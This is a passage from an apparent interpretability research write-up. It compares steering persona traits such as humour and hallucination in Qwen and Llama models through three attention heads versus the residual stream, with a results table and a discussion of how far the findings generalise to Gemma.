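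Steering only the three heads usually damaged the text less than steering the residual stream did. The table shows some results for raising a trait. Each score is the average trait score, out of 100, that the method could reach with coherence at 80 or above.

| Where the vector was added | Qwen, humorous | Llama, helpless | Llama, hallucinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the feed-forward block | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
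| Residual stream after the attention block | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Output of the whole attention block | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| The three heads only | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |

The three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama, where each case was raising or suppressing one of the six traits. In Llama, the residual stream after attention worked better for raising evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The paper suggests that harmful responses involve more than style and depend partly on other circuits.

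If steering three heads produces most of a trait's effect with less loss of coherence, a residual-stream vector probably contains components that the trait doesn't need. This is better evidence for inert or harmful extra components than the tests with random perpendicular vectors were. Locating the heads doesn't identify the trait, however, because the same heads serve both humour and malice. The two traits must differ in what the heads write, which could be one ready-made direction per trait or a mixture of simpler ones.

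The findings fit selection fairly well, since a route that the model uses for prompted personas is also a good place to steer. But they don't establish what information the heads carry. The heads might only pass along the system prompt's instruction to be evil, although removing the layer 20 heads did not lower Qwen's instruction-following score. Testing a base model as it continues a story about Alex would show whether the same route exists before instruction training.

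The route may also be less compact in other models. In Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, important heads were spread over several layers, and in Gemma the persona direction turned sharply more than once. A vector taken from one layer of such a model would represent the trait only as it was at that layer, and later layers could still change the direction substantially.
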